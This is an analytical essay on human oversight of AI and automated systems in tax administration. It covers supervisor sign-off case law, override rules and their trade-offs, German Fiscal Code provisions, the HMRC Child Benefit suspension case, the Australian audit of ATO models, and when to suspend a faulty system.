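Courts ask whether the right person approved the penalty in writing and on time, not how carefully that person reviewed it. The clearest recent statement of this is the U.S. Tax Court's opinion in *Computer Sciences Corporation v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2025), also by Judge Lauber. The company had claimed a capital loss of $651.2 million, and the IRS imposed a penalty of $45.6 million. The agent's supervisor approved it the day he received the draft, and again on three more documents over the next two months.

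The company admitted that the supervisor had signed in time but argued that he had not meaningfully reviewed the penalty. It pointed to a worksheet that the agent had filled in and the supervisor had signed. One question on the worksheet was whether the company had attached either of two disclosure forms to its return. The company had attached neither, so the instructions were to skip the next question, which was whether it had a reasonable basis for its tax position. The company said it had disclosed the deal on a different form.

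The U.S. Tax Court held that the statute requires written approval but does not require an explanation or proof of effort. It noted that no court had ever required "any particular level of substantive review". Earlier decisions had dismissed questions about a supervisor's thoroughness as "immaterial and wholly irrelevant". Bloomberg Law's *U.S. Tax Court Memorandum Decision Upholds IRS Penalties on Conservation Easement Deduction* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the Tax Court again upheld an approval because the agent's immediate supervisor had signed.

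Before signing, the supervisor in Computer Sciences had met the company's representatives and recorded their argument in handwritten notes. The court found that he would have passed even a test of reasoned decision-making. But under the rule it applied, his signatures would have satisfied the statute even if he had never opened the file.

Most appeals courts require only that the supervisor sign before the penalty is assessed and while still able to refuse. Under European data protection guidelines, a reviewer should likewise have the authority to change a decision, but should also consider the relevant data.

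There is a good argument for the courts' restraint. The Tax Court decides for itself whether a penalty is due, so Computer Sciences can still raise its defence at trial. If judges also examined each supervisor's reasoning, many tax cases would include a second trial about how the IRS conducted the audit. But the Tax Court's review protects only taxpayers who go to court. For someone who pays after the first letter, the supervisor may be the only person who checks the agent's work.

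Court cases also cannot show how often supervisors comply, although one case is enough to show that the check can fail. In a Second Circuit case published by FindLaw, the government did not claim that supervisors had approved the penalties before the IRS imposed them. It argued, among other things, that the taxpayers could not raise the point because a court had already ruled on the penalties. To judge whether the rule improves penalties, the IRS would need to know how many proposals supervisors reject and how many approved penalties later turn out to be wrong.

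### How far the comparison with AI goes

A missing approval cancels the penalty, which helps explain why the rule requires so little of the supervisor. Each extra requirement would give taxpayers another way to escape a deserved penalty, and the Treasury rejected most of the commenters' proposals largely for that reason. There would be the same pressure to keep a sign-off rule for AI minimal if every defective check cancelled the decision. If the agency only had to repeat the review, the rule could require more, such as a note of which documents the reviewer had read, but the agency would have less reason to get the review right the first time.

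Like the worksheet in Computer Sciences, an AI system's screen or summary can lead a reviewer to overlook the question that matters. The court reasonably let the supervisor rely on the agent's answer about the missing forms, since the agent had examined the return and the supervisor could ask him about it. If an AI system fills in the worksheet, there may be no employee who has read the return, so the supervisor should check the answer against the original.

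The comparison is weaker on timing. Much of the dispute over section 6751(b) concerns agents who might use a penalty to get a settlement. A model has no such motive, so early supervisor approval does less to restrain it. The greater risk with a model is that it repeats the same mistake in thousands of cases. Penalty approvals also usually follow an audit that has produced a file and given the taxpayer a chance to respond, whereas someone who reviews AI flags may have only a score to go on and a few minutes to decide.

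The exception for automated penalties could become a bigger problem as the IRS uses more AI. In Walquist, the software applied a fixed formula, but under the regulations the exception depends only on whether a program generated the notice, not on how it determined the penalty. On that wording, if a machine-learning model classified a taxpayer as careless and sent him a penalty notice, the penalty would need a supervisor's approval only if he objected and an employee considered his objection. If the model instead advised an agent, who then proposed the penalty, a supervisor would have to approve it.

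When commenters argued that some penalties should never be exempt from supervisor approval, the IRS replied that whether to automate a penalty was outside the scope of the regulations. A court might still hold that a model that judges carelessness does not "calculate" a penalty. The federal rules on high-impact AI would probably require human oversight of such a model, but taxpayers cannot enforce them. Congress could remove the doubt by limiting the exception to penalties that follow from a fixed formula.

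## Rules for overriding a single output

Under the American penalty rule, a supervisor can stop a penalty by withholding her signature. An official who disagrees with an AI system often has to intervene, because many outputs take effect by default. He needs to know which changes he can make alone, which need a colleague's consent, and what he has to record.

### The forms an override can take

| Override | Example | Who should have the authority | Reasons to record |
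|---|---|---|---|
| Drop a flagged case | The "hidden income" turns out to be a tax-free inheritance | The reviewer up to a set amount, with an independent specialist above it | The fact that answers the flag and the document that proves it |
| Add an unflagged case | A builder with a low risk score has bought no materials all year | The reviewer proposes and a manager approves | The fact that raised the doubt, written down before the audit opens |
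| Change an amount | The system proposes €9,000 of extra tax, but the receipts support €4,000 | The reviewer, within a limit on the size of the change | The new calculation, and the taxpayer's reply if the tax goes up |
| Hold an automatic step | Software is about to seize wages from someone who has just sent proof of payment | Any official handling the case, for a few days | One line at first, and a fuller reason to extend the hold |
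| Pass the case up | The reviewer can't tell which of two tax rules applies | Any reviewer | The question he cannot answer |

Pausing a seizure should be the easiest override, because the agency can resume the seizure the next day and loses little if the official was wrong. Holding a refund should require a stronger reason and a firm end date, because the taxpayer has to wait for the money.

An official could add a case for audit to harass a neighbour or a friend's competitor, even if the auditor finds nothing. If he has to record his reason before he opens the audit, he can't search the taxpayer's records first and invent a justification afterwards.

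The limit on an official's authority to change an amount should depend on the size of the change. Reducing a €2 million assessment by €500 is a small decision, while reducing it to zero is a very large one.

Referring a case to a manager works as an override only if the output has no effect until the manager decides. Otherwise the agency may refuse a refund before the manager has answered the reviewer's question.

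### When overrides do more good than harm

Whether overrides improve decisions depends on five quantities. Let *e* be the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong, *d* the reviewer's detection rate and *f* his false override rate. *L* is the cost of missing an error, and *M* is the cost of spoiling a right answer. Overrides help when

e · d · L > (1 − e) · f · M

The left side is the average benefit per output from correcting errors. The right side is the average harm from changing outputs that were right.

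Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs and 10 percent are wrong. A reviewer catches half of the 100 errors and wrongly changes 5 percent of the 900 right answers. He corrects 50 outputs and spoils 45, so the agency gains five right answers. If he wrongly changes 6 percent instead, he spoils 54 and leaves the agency with four more wrong answers than if he had accepted everything. If both kinds of mistake are equally serious, he breaks even when he wrongly changes just under 5.6 percent of the right answers.

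An agency would struggle to measure such a small difference. If it checked all 900 right outputs and found that the reviewer had changed 45, his true false override rate could plausibly be from 3.8 to 6.6 percent, so the agency couldn't tell whether he was helping. A reviewer with a much higher detection rate, or a much lower false override rate, would be easier to judge.

The result can reverse if missed errors and spoiled right answers are not equally harmful. If a missed error does twice as much harm as a spoiled right answer, the reviewer with the 6 percent rate becomes useful, because his corrections prevent 100 units of harm and his mistakes cause 54. If a spoiled answer does twice as much harm as a missed error, even the reviewer with the 5 percent rate does more harm than good, because he prevents 50 units and causes 90.

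The costs matter most when the output is only a recommendation to look at a return. In the earlier example, 700 of 1,000 flags were false alarms. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, dropping every flag would be better under the formula, since this corrects 700 outputs and makes 300 correct ones wrong. But if a needless check costs €200 and an undetected error costs €2,000, dropping every flag saves €140,000 and loses €600,000. The accountable official should set these costs in writing, including the harm to taxpayers, because otherwise each reviewer will apply their own.

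A better model is also harder to improve on. If changing a right output does as much harm as leaving a wrong one in place, and 10 percent of outputs are wrong, a reviewer has to be more than nine times as likely to change a wrong output as a right one for his overrides to do more good than harm. If the agency improves the model so that only 2 percent are wrong, he has to be more than 49 times as likely. A reviewer who was helping before may then do harm overall, even if he works the same way. The agency could respond by letting him override only certain types of output, such as those where the model is known to be weak.

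The formula leaves out the cost of the review. If each check costs €10, the agency spends €10,000 on the 1,000 outputs to gain five right answers, so each one has to be worth more than €2,000. The formula also counts every output as either right or wrong, which suits a decision to open an audit better than an amount of tax. An official who changes €9,000 to €6,000 when the correct figure is €4,000 has improved the result without getting it right. For amounts, it is better to measure how far the figure was from the correct one before and after the change.

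### Germany's built-in override

The German statute that allows automation also provides for human intervention. The Taxation Modernization Act, which introduced rules on fully automated tax procedures, took effect on 1 January 2017, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Taxation*. German authorities also use machine learning to predict risks in tax returns and sort taxpayers into risk categories, according to the University of Antwerp's *State of use of AI tax systems*.

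The rules are in the Fiscal Code, which Omnilex's *Abgabenordnung (AO)* reproduces with amendments up to February 2026. Section 155(4) lets the authorities make, correct or revoke a tax assessment entirely by machine, based on the information they hold and the taxpayer's own statements, unless they have reason to have an official handle the case.

Under section 88(5), officials must examine the cases that the risk management system flags and may select others themselves. The system must also select enough cases at random for officials to examine in full, and the authorities must regularly check whether it achieves its aims.

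If the system flags one item on a return, such as a home office deduction, the code requires an official to examine that item but not necessarily the rest of the return. Cases selected by an official or at random get a full examination.

These requirements support each other. Suppose a system passes 90,000 returns and officials examine 900 of them at random. If they find errors in 27, or 3 percent, about 2,700 of the passed returns probably contain errors. The random check shows the authority how much the system misses and helps officials learn which unflagged returns are worth pulling.

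Taxpayers can also take a case out of the automatic process by filling in the field of the return for additional or differing information, which section 155(4) treats as a reason for an official to handle the matter. *Steuerfalle Freitextfeld?*, by Zumwinkel, Lattmann and Freys, describes this as an exception to largely automated assessment. The rule gives German taxpayers a human check before the decision, whereas British law lets an agency wait until the taxpayer complains. But it helps only people who know they have something to explain.

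Section 88(5) does not expressly allow officials to drop a flag, but other rules imply that they can. The German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages, 2026) explains that section 88(1) requires the authorities to consider all relevant circumstances, including those in the taxpayer's favour. An official who finds such facts cannot ignore them and base the tax on the flag.

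The courts would probably take the same view. *An Erroneous Determination by an AI-Driven Fiscal Program* (Zußner and Wang, 2026) compares how several legal systems would treat an invented taxpayer whom an algorithm wrongly flags for fraud. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, writing on Germany, conclude that a tax court would demand a detailed justification and would not accept the flag as one. They also write that the flag would have no value as evidence in a criminal case.

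The German model has weaknesses. The code does not specify how many random checks are "enough", and it requires the authorities to consider administrative economy when they design the system. It also forbids them to publish details that could endanger uniform and lawful taxation. In *Modernisierung Besteuerungsverfahren*, written for two associations of judges, Lutter and Kreth (2015) objected to the draft law because secret instructions and risk rules, combined with fully automated processing, moved too much of the legislature's power to the executive.

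Some secrecy is justified, because a taxpayer who knows the system ignores deductions below €1,000 can claim €999. That argument is much weaker for the share of returns that officials check at random. Publishing that share, say 1 percent, would do little to help a cheat, and parliament could then judge whether it was high enough.

Lack of time also limits overrides. Officials often have less than 20 minutes to check an employee's tax return (Kube 2021, in *Steuer 4.0*). They have the legal power to pull any case, but under that pressure they have little reason to add to their workload.

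### Overrides for and against the taxpayer

An agency could let officials override the system more freely when the change helps the taxpayer. A family that waits six months for a refund it is owed may be unable to pay its rent, while losing the same amount would hardly affect the treasury. Officials also have powers that taxpayers lack, so it seems fair to make it harder for officials to use those powers than to refrain from using them.

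The best objection is that nobody appeals on behalf of the treasury. If an official wrongly adds €3,000 to a bill, the taxpayer will probably complain and someone will look at the file again, but if the official wrongly removes €3,000, the mistake may never be found. Section 85 of the German Fiscal Code requires authorities to ensure that taxes are neither "understated" nor "levied unjustly", in the translation in LawEuro's *I. General. 3rd Subchapter. Taxation principles, evidence* (2021).

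Overrides that hurt a taxpayer and overrides that help one therefore need checks at different times. Before overriding the system's output against a taxpayer, an official should have evidence and give the taxpayer a chance to reply. An official who wants to help a taxpayer should be able to act at once in small cases, and the agency should review a random sample of these decisions afterwards. A second official should have to approve large changes in either direction.

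This arrangement still favours the taxpayer in small cases, and some people will keep money they owe. That is acceptable if the samples show that the losses are smaller than the harm from delay. If the losses are larger, the agency can lower the amount an official may release alone.

### Reason codes, free text and second signatures

A reason code is a fixed option the official picks from a list, such as "data out of date" or "lawful exception". Codes take seconds to use and are easy to count. If officials choose "data out of date" for 300 overrides in a month, somebody should look at the data feed. But a code doesn't show whether the official had evidence, and busy people tend to choose the first option that roughly fits.

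Free text can explain an unusual case, but it takes longer to write than a code and is hard to count. Officials may also fill the box with a stock phrase such as "reviewed, no concerns". A sensible compromise is one code and one sentence naming the deciding document, such as "Lawful exception: the notary's letter of 4 May shows an inheritance." An appeals officer can check that sentence in a minute if the agency has stored the letter with the case.

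The agency should ask for the same when an official accepts a harmful output, so that overriding takes no more effort than accepting. For harmless outputs, such as reminder letters, a click is enough.

A requirement for a second signature can create a similar imbalance. Verkündung Bayern's *Zeichnungsvorbehalte der Sachgebietsleiterin/des Sachgebietsleiters* (2015) lists the decisions that a section head in a Bavarian tax office must sign, including late-filing surcharges that exceed €1,000 or differ from the amount the computer calculated. If the computer calculates a surcharge of €400, an official can accept it alone but needs the section head's signature to change it to €350.

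The computer treats everyone alike, and requiring a signature for every change makes it harder for an official to reduce surcharges for people he likes. But requiring one for small changes has a serious drawback, because a busy official will let a doubtful surcharge stand rather than seek a signature. The office could instead require signatures only for changes above, say, €200, and check a sample of the rest.

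The same list requires a section head's signature for manual assessments of income tax, corporation tax or VAT that lead to a refund of more than €10,000. This protects the treasury against mistakes and fraud by staff. But an office that applied such a rule only to manual work would discourage officials from pulling large refunds out of the automatic process, because doing so would create extra work for their superiors. The threshold should be the same whether a person or a program prepared the refund, though the office could check automatic refunds by sampling.

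### What happens when nobody acts

Every system needs a rule for cases that no official reaches in time. The output can take effect, lapse, or stay suspended until someone decides. This rule can affect more people than the override rules, because it applies whenever staff are ill, overloaded or undecided.

In Germany, the machine issues the assessment unless something prompts an official to step in. An official can override it most easily before it finishes processing, because under section 155(4) the authority's decision counts as made when processing ends. To correct a mistake after that, the official needs a legal ground, or the taxpayer has to object. In the Bavarian list, many such corrections also need the section head's signature.

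German employers and other bodies send data directly to the tax authorities. Under section 150(7), these data can count as the taxpayer's own statements unless he enters something different in the field provided. This saves people from copying figures the authority already has. But if an employer reports €52,000 instead of €25,000 and the employee doesn't notice, the wrong figure can enter the assessment as his own statement.

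The default when no one acts on an output should depend on who would suffer from a mistake and whether the agency can undo it. A recommendation to audit someone can lapse after, for example, 90 days, because the agency can open an audit later if the law still allows it. A proposal to increase someone's tax based on a score should never take effect just because no one acted on it. A reminder letter can go out automatically.

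Refund holds are harder. If they lapse automatically, fraudsters can send thousands of claims at once and wait for the queue to overflow, but if they continue indefinitely, the agency's delays can keep honest people from getting their refunds. An expired hold should therefore go to a manager who must decide, as suggested earlier. The agency could automatically release only small refunds to people whose identity and bank account it has already confirmed.

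The agency should also record "no action" separately from "accepted". Otherwise it will count unread files in its statistics as cases where an official agreed with the model.

### Favouritism and bribery

Officials can abuse the power to override an output to make money. An official who can drop a flag on €50,000 of unpaid tax could ask the taxpayer for a €5,000 bribe, and both would gain. One who can add cases could demand money from someone by threatening an audit.

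Abolishing overrides would remove these opportunities but leave taxpayers with every error the model makes. It might not end the corruption either, because whoever enters the data or sets the threshold could still sell a favourable result. That might be harder to detect than an override recorded under an official's name.

A simple protection is to keep officials from choosing their own cases. If software assigns flags at random among qualified staff, a taxpayer cannot know in advance whom to bribe. Random assignment leaves some expertise unused when one official knows a particular trade better than the others, so an agency might assign cases at random within a group of specialists.

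Officials also need to stay out of cases involving people they know. Under the Bavarian list, the responsible section head signs the tax matters of the office's employees, and the deputy signs for employees in that section head's own section. The rule extends to spouses, and to children who could be assessed jointly. It doesn't cover friends or business partners, whom the office could identify only if officials had to declare them.

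Some of the Bavarian rules depend on where the refund goes. A section head must sign a refund to anyone other than the taxpayer, with exceptions for spouses and financial institutions. The cashier's office can approve certain refunds of up to €5,000 without its head's signature if they go to the bank account or address already on file. AI overrides should follow the same principle. It should be easy to release a refund to a known account, but a refund to a recently changed account should need a second person's approval.

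Random checks afterwards can deter officials even if the agency examines few cases. Suppose an official takes bribes to drop ten flags. If the agency re-examines 2 percent of dropped flags, it has an 18 percent chance of checking at least one of them. If it re-examines 10 percent, the chance rises to 65 percent. The agency can focus its checks on large cases and on patterns such as one official repeatedly dropping flags on clients of the same tax adviser. Such a pattern does not prove corruption, because the adviser may send good documents.

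These checks should not make honest officials afraid to disagree with the model. Section 32 of the German code offers some protection. An official whose breach of duty leads to too little tax or too large a refund can be held liable only if the breach "is punishable by law" (translation from LawEuro, *Fifth Chapter. Limited liability of public officials*, 2021). An official who drops a flag after honestly misreading a contract therefore doesn't have to pay the missing tax himself, but one who takes a bribe is not protected.

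### What a low override rate means

Managers can easily count overrides, and a low rate looks like good news. But the override rate combines three quantities:

override rate = e · d + (1 − e) · f

A low rate can mean that the model makes few mistakes, or that the reviewer notices few of them. The following example compares two offices that each handle 1,000 outputs:

| | Good model, attentive reviewer | Poor model, inattentive reviewer |
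|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 20 | 200 |
| Errors corrected | 16 | 16 |
| Right answers spoiled | 4 | 4 |
| Override rate | 2 percent | 2 percent |
| Errors that remain | 4 | 184 |

A manager could not tell these offices apart by comparing their override rates or by examining the overrides themselves. In both offices, the reviewer overrode 20 outputs and was right about 16 of them. The difference is among the 980 outputs that each reviewer accepted.

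An agency can use blind re-review to check whether officials were right to accept or override the model's output. It gives a random sample of finished cases, including ones where the output was accepted, to a second official, who works from the original documents without seeing the output or the first reviewer's decision. A senior colleague then settles the cases where the two officials reach different results.

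If each office re-reviews 200 accepted outputs, the senior colleague should confirm about one error in the office with the good model and about 38 in the other, a difference large enough to see even in a modest sample. At 55 minutes per case, the re-review takes each office about 183 hours, plus the time to settle disagreements.

The senior colleague is essential because the second official also makes mistakes. If the second official wrongly disputes 5 percent of correct results, he will challenge about ten sound decisions in a sample of 200. Unless the senior colleague reviews those challenges, the office with the good model would seem to have a serious problem.

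The second official must also be unaware of the earlier result. A note in the file that reads "high risk, confirmed" would reveal it. If both officials rely on the same incorrect report from an employer, they may reach the same wrong answer. The agency should therefore obtain fresh evidence for some of the sample, for instance by calling the employer.

A high override rate is also ambiguous, because it may come from a poor model or from a prejudiced or corrupt reviewer. Blind re-review of the overridden cases can show whether the changes were justified. Setting a target for the rate would make it useless as a measure, because officials who must override 5 percent of outputs will do so whether or not that many are wrong.

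When a second review finds many missed errors, the agency should check which documents the second official used and how long the review took. Telling the first reviewer to pay more attention will not help if the errors were in records that the first reviewer could not open, or if the second official needed an hour for a case that the first reviewer had to finish in 15 minutes.

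## Suspending a whole system

Overriding a decision does not change the system that made it. To end a mistake that affects many people, somebody has to notice that separate cases share a cause, and somebody with enough authority has to stop the system or the faulty part of it.

### Why reviewers miss a shared cause

Suppose an employer's payroll software sends a tax agency wrong wage figures for 75 employees, and a model flags all 75 for under-reporting their income. The agency divides 40,000 flags a year among 25 reviewers, so each reviewer gets about three of these cases among 1,600. In each case, the reviewer checks the payslips, sees that the taxpayer was right and drops the flag. All 25 reviewers can decide their cases correctly without anyone learning that the employer's data are wrong, and the model will flag the same people again next year.

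An analyst who sorted the reviewers' reason codes by employer would find the pattern in minutes. Reviewers also need a way to report a suspicion they can't prove. These reports should go to the accountable official and the independent assurer at the same time, because an official who answers for a model's results may be slow to believe bad news about it.

Complaints and appeals can reveal faults that reviewers miss, but they depend on taxpayers who understand what happened and have the energy to object. Appeals also take months. If the complaints office sorts its letters by region or type of tax, it will spread letters about the same fault over many categories, so it should also count letters by the system involved.

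### A trigger for an investigation

A random sample can uncover errors that nobody complains about. Suppose an agency accepts that 5 percent of a system's outputs will be wrong, and every month an official checks 200 outputs against the original documents. The sample should contain about 10 errors (200 × 0.05), but chance will push the number up or down. The standard deviation, which measures the typical size of these swings, is

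√(200 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 3.1

Seventeen errors is a little over two standard deviations above 10. If the true error rate is still 5 percent, a sample will contain 17 or more errors only about 2.4 percent of the time, so 17 is a sensible threshold for starting an investigation.

Seventeen errors in a monthly sample of 200 outputs is too low a threshold for shutting down a system. A system that works as intended, with a 5 percent error rate, has about a 25 percent chance of reaching 17 errors at least once in 12 monthly samples. The investigators can begin by drawing another 200 outputs. If the error rate is still 5 percent, the chance that both samples contain at least 17 errors is less than one in 1,700.

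Finding fewer than 17 errors is only weak evidence that the true error rate has not risen. If the rate has doubled to 10 percent, the sample will reach the trigger only about four times in five, and at 8 percent, it will reach it less than half the time. Ten errors in 200 outputs is consistent with a true rate of about 2.4 to 9 percent.

The total can also hide a high error rate in a small group. If a system is wrong about half the people in a group that makes up 2 percent of cases, the sample will include about four people from that group and two errors. The agency therefore needs separate, larger samples from groups it has reason to worry about. A sample of flagged returns also misses any return the model wrongly failed to flag, and a simple count of errors gives a needless reminder letter the same weight as a withheld refund. For the worst mistakes, such as seizing the wrong person's wages,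 one case should be enough to start an investigation.

### The HMRC child benefit case

HMRC pays Child Benefit, a weekly payment to parents, to about 6.9 million families. Parents who move abroad usually lose it, but many don't tell HMRC they have left. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes how HMRC tried to find them. In a 2024 pilot, the Home Office, which controls the UK's borders, compared 200,000 randomly chosen claimants with airline passenger data and picked out those who seemed to have been away for at least 12 weeks. The Home Office warned HMRC that the data could not prove where someone lived. The data included people who booked a flight but never took it, and did not cover anyone who came home by ferry or train.

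Before HMRC contacted anyone, its experienced staff therefore checked Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers report wages, for signs of a current British job. This check removed about one match in eight. HMRC suspended payments to 3,656 of the remaining families and found that 61 percent were ineligible.

In May 2025, staff at a working-level workshop moved the PAYE check to the end of the process, so that it happened only after HMRC had stopped the payments. HMRC told the auditors that staffing was the main reason. The experienced staff it had planned to use were not available in time, and the check required too much judgment for the temporary staff who replaced them. A minister said in a written answer (UK Parliament, 2025) that HMRC had left out the check "to streamline the process". The staffing explanation is more useful to other agencies because, on that account,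 HMRC went ahead without a safeguard when it lacked the staff to carry it out.

Between August and October 2025, HMRC suspended Child Benefit payments to 23,794 families. Marks (2026), HMRC's chief executive, told Parliament's Treasury Committee that by 27 July 2026 HMRC had confirmed that about 14,400 were eligible and 9,300 were not, with about 100 cases still open. The number of eligible families may be slightly too high, because HMRC later let parents confirm their eligibility by phone without documents. In Northern Ireland, 744 of the 826 families were eligible. The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit* explains that many people there fly from Dublin because it is cheaper. Someone who flew out of Belfast and came home by road from Dublin looked like an emigrant. In The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted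 across the UK*, one claimant, who worked at Tesco, said his PAYE records would have shown that he lived in the UK.

The programme may not have involved AI. The OECD's *HMRC AI System Wrongly Cuts Child Benefits for Thousands* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, calls it an AI system, but AI wrote that summary. The National Audit Office describes a comparison of two sets of records, which needs no machine learning. HMRC also said it made no automated decisions, because its staff suspended each payment manually. If so, a person acted in all 23,794 cases, and the fault still continued for almost three months.

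HMRC had early evidence that something was wrong. In the four weeks before 29 September, it handled between 4 and 8 calls a week for every 100 open enquiries. It handled 13 in the week beginning 29 September and was handling 19 a week by early November. But complaints about Child Benefit as a whole did not rise, probably because these families were only about 0.3 percent of all claimants. Appeals were far too slow to serve as a warning, because requests to reconsider a decision became numerous only in the spring of 2026, months after HMRC had stopped opening new enquiries.

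Another HMRC figure, the share of claimants with a match, was falsely reassuring. The Home Office searched 12 months of travel for the pilot but five years for the full programme, a change nobody had planned. HMRC did not notice at first because the share stayed about the same.

A random sample of early cases could have exposed the missing PAYE check before HMRC had made a tenth of the suspensions. HMRC had opened only about 2,000 enquiries by mid-September, when it began to open far more each week. A simplified PAYE check later cleared 5,327 of the 23,794 families, or 22 percent. If the early cases were similar, a sample of 200 would have included about 45 families with evidence of a British job.

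Completed cases would have been a poor substitute for a random sample. Only 8 percent of the cases HMRC had closed by the end of December were ineligible, compared with 39 percent of those closed by July. Eligible parents had good reason to answer quickly, so their cases closed first.

HMRC halted the programme itself, after outside pressure. In mid-October, as calls rose and journalists and MPs raised the alarm, it recognised that it had to act. But it opened 5,240 enquiries in the week beginning 20 October, more than in any other week, and didn't stop opening new ones until the end of the month. If it had stopped on 20 October, about 5,600 families would have kept their payments, of whom about 3,400 were probably eligible. HMRC's internal auditors found that no single senior official had been responsible for the programme, and that staff had made key decisions at too low a level. Removing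 a check from every case should require an executive's approval.

Stopping new enquiries did not restore the payments HMRC had already suspended. HMRC trained its new staff to run the simplified PAYE check and used it to restore the 5,327 payments by mid-November. It also apologised, gave parents four more weeks to reply and offered compensation, although by April 2026 it had paid only £3,200 to 51 people. At the end of December it still had open enquiries into about 1,000 families who turned out to be eligible.

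The programme restarted in March 2026 with 50 new enquiries a week, and a separate team checked how staff handled every case. The PAYE check again came first. Parents now have a month to reply before HMRC suspends anything. This is probably the most valuable change, because most eligible families who are wrongly matched now have to complete a form and some paperwork instead of losing income. Marks reports that almost half of the about 650 cases closed by 27 July were ineligible. That share may rise if eligible families are again the quickest to reply.

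### The duty to stop at the IRS

The IRS policy of February 2026 gives a named official a duty that nobody clearly had at HMRC. When high-impact AI is "not performing at an appropriate level", the accountable official must make and carry out a plan to discontinue the system until it complies with the rules. If the agency cannot properly reduce the risk, it must stop using the system, which means suspending access, halting operations, securing the data and starting to repair the damage.

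The policy does not define an appropriate level or set a deadline for the plan, so a faulty model could keep selecting people for audit while the official works on the plan. When an agency approves a system, it could close these gaps by writing down the error count that starts an investigation and the number of days the official then has to decide. It could also let the assurer pause the system during those days.

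Any such trigger needs data on how cases turned out, so the shortage of audit results that IRS officials warned GAO about would make it harder to prove that a model has gone wrong, as well as to retrain it. If the 200 monthly checks in the earlier example fell to 50, chance alone would often produce 5 errors, and the agency would have to raise the trigger from 5 to 7 to keep false alarms rare. It would then notice a doubling of the error rate less than a quarter of the time, compared with about 80 percent with 200 checks. An agency that saves money on audits may therefore keep using a bad model because it no longer has the evidence to justify suspending it.

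### The Australian audit

In a February 2025 report, Australia's national audit office called the Australian Taxation Office's arrangements for AI "partly effective". Of the 43 models in production, 32 (74 percent) had no completed data ethics assessment, which is an internal review of risks such as unfairness and loss of privacy.

That figure overstates how often the agency broke its own rules. Since January 2022, those rules have required assessments, but only for new or significantly changed models. By the agency's count, 24 models fell into those groups, and 14 of them (58 percent) had no assessment. The ANAO thought the agency was too reluctant to class changes as significant, so the number of breaches may be higher.

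The findings on monitoring matter more for suspension. The auditors examined 14 models the agency had put into use between July 2023 and May 2024, and found no evidence of ongoing performance monitoring for any of them. The agency had developed technical performance measures for only one. It said these were difficult to develop for ten of the models because they search for patterns without having examples of right answers. That is a real difficulty, but officials can still investigate a sample of the cases these models pick out.

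The agency also had no defined measures for deciding when to retrain or retire a model. It told the auditors that it might retire a model if a better one was available, if staff found its output less useful or if it cost too much to run, but it did not list harm to taxpayers as a reason.

Impressive figures can be of little help in deciding whether to stop a model. For two models that look for doubtful work-expense claims, the agency reported that about 98 and 99.6 percent of closed cases ended with a change to at least one claim. These rates do not show how large the changes were or how many bad claims the models missed. The agency measured a baseline before introducing the models, but its regular reports did not compare the results with that baseline.

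It was also not always clear who was responsible for a model. The auditors recommended that the agency define this for each model and system. A panel set up in 2021 to settle difficult questions of data ethics had not met by April 2024. The agency also had no complete list of its AI, and nobody could suspend a system that was missing from the list. In September 2024 it told the auditors that they had seen every use, but a month later it told a parliamentary committee about AI that had processed 36 million documents.

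The Australian Taxation Office confirmed in *ATO welcomes ANAO audit report on governance of AI* that it had accepted all seven recommendations. It planned to finish a register of its models by March 2025 and an AI policy with guidance on risk by December 2025. It had already told staff in May 2024 to monitor performance and review models every six months. The full monitoring system is due in December 2026, almost two years after the audit. The agency has also published its *ATO AI transparency statement*, which it last changed in May 2026. These are mostly the agency's own plans and descriptions, and only a new audit could establish whether someone now stops a failing model in time.

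Data quality matters, but managers are also responsible when AI fails. In the Australian Taxation Office's *Speech to Australian Government Data Summit*, an official understated that responsibility when summing up the agency's view of failure: "AI doesn't fail, the data does." HMRC knew in the pilot that its travel data had gaps, and the pilot worked much better because staff checked the matches before acting on them.

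### What makes stopping hard

When a budget counts on savings from a system, an official who stops that system also creates a shortfall. HMRC expected its programme to save about £350 million over five years, and the government paid for 180 extra staff on the basis of that plan. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised unlawful welfare debts, also came with a savings forecast.

A pause can cost much less than one would expect from the target. When HMRC paused, it postponed about 14,700 matches. If 39 percent of the matched families were ineligible, about 5,700 wrong payments continued. At the average Child Benefit payment of about £37 a week, they cost roughly £210,000 a week, or less than £4 million over the four months before the restart. HMRC can try to recover some of that money. Without the pause, about 9,000 eligible families would probably have lost their payments temporarily.

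Pressure to make up the money may return once the system is running again. Marks expects the programme to save less than planned, and HMRC is working with the Home Office on ways to limit the shortfall. One proposal is to search travel over a longer period, although the unplanned move to five years increased the risk of false matches in 2025. HMRC promises that this time it will exclude absences that ended before the family's claim began.

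An agency may be unable to stop one model without affecting others. GAO, for example, describes a contract for a platform that supports an IRS data warehouse and several AI uses. IRS policy directs staff to include a term in contracts for large language models that makes the seller pay decommissioning costs if the IRS ends the contract over the seller's breach. But a model can meet the contract's terms and still harm some taxpayers, and if the IRS ends the contract for that reason, it may have to pay those costs itself. Before signing, agencies should therefore negotiate the right to pause a single use at a known price.

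Contracts can also end for reasons unrelated to performance. The IRS cancelled the contract for one of its translation tools, and the officials responsible for it told GAO that nobody had consulted them. Officials who used the tool said it had advantages over the one that remained. In June 2025 the agency listed 14 AI uses as paused and nine as retired, but these numbers alone do not show whether anyone had found a fault.

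Suspending a system is harder when an agency has lost the capacity to do the work manually. Suppose 100,000 refund claims arrive each week and the agency switches off a faulty filter that screens them. Its 25 reviewers have about 750 hours a week, enough to read 3,000 claims at 15 minutes each. If the agency holds the other 97,000, honest people wait for their refunds because of its mistake. If it pays them all, some of the money goes to thieves. An accountable official who sees only these two choices will probably leave the filter on.

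A fallback gives the official a third choice. The agency might pay refunds to bank accounts it already knows and hold only large claims that go to new accounts, with a threshold that leaves about 3,000 a week for the reviewers. The right fallback depends on the system:

| System | What the agency can do without it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Audit selection model | Let auditors choose cases and add random ones | Possibly fewer productive audits |
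| Refund fraud filter | Apply a few fixed rules and review the riskiest claims | More fraud, and delays for some honest people |
| Automated collection letters | Postpone the letters | Older debts, which are harder to collect |
| Chatbot | Publish approved answers and add phone staff | Longer queues |
| AI summaries of case files | Have officials read the originals | Fewer finished cases |

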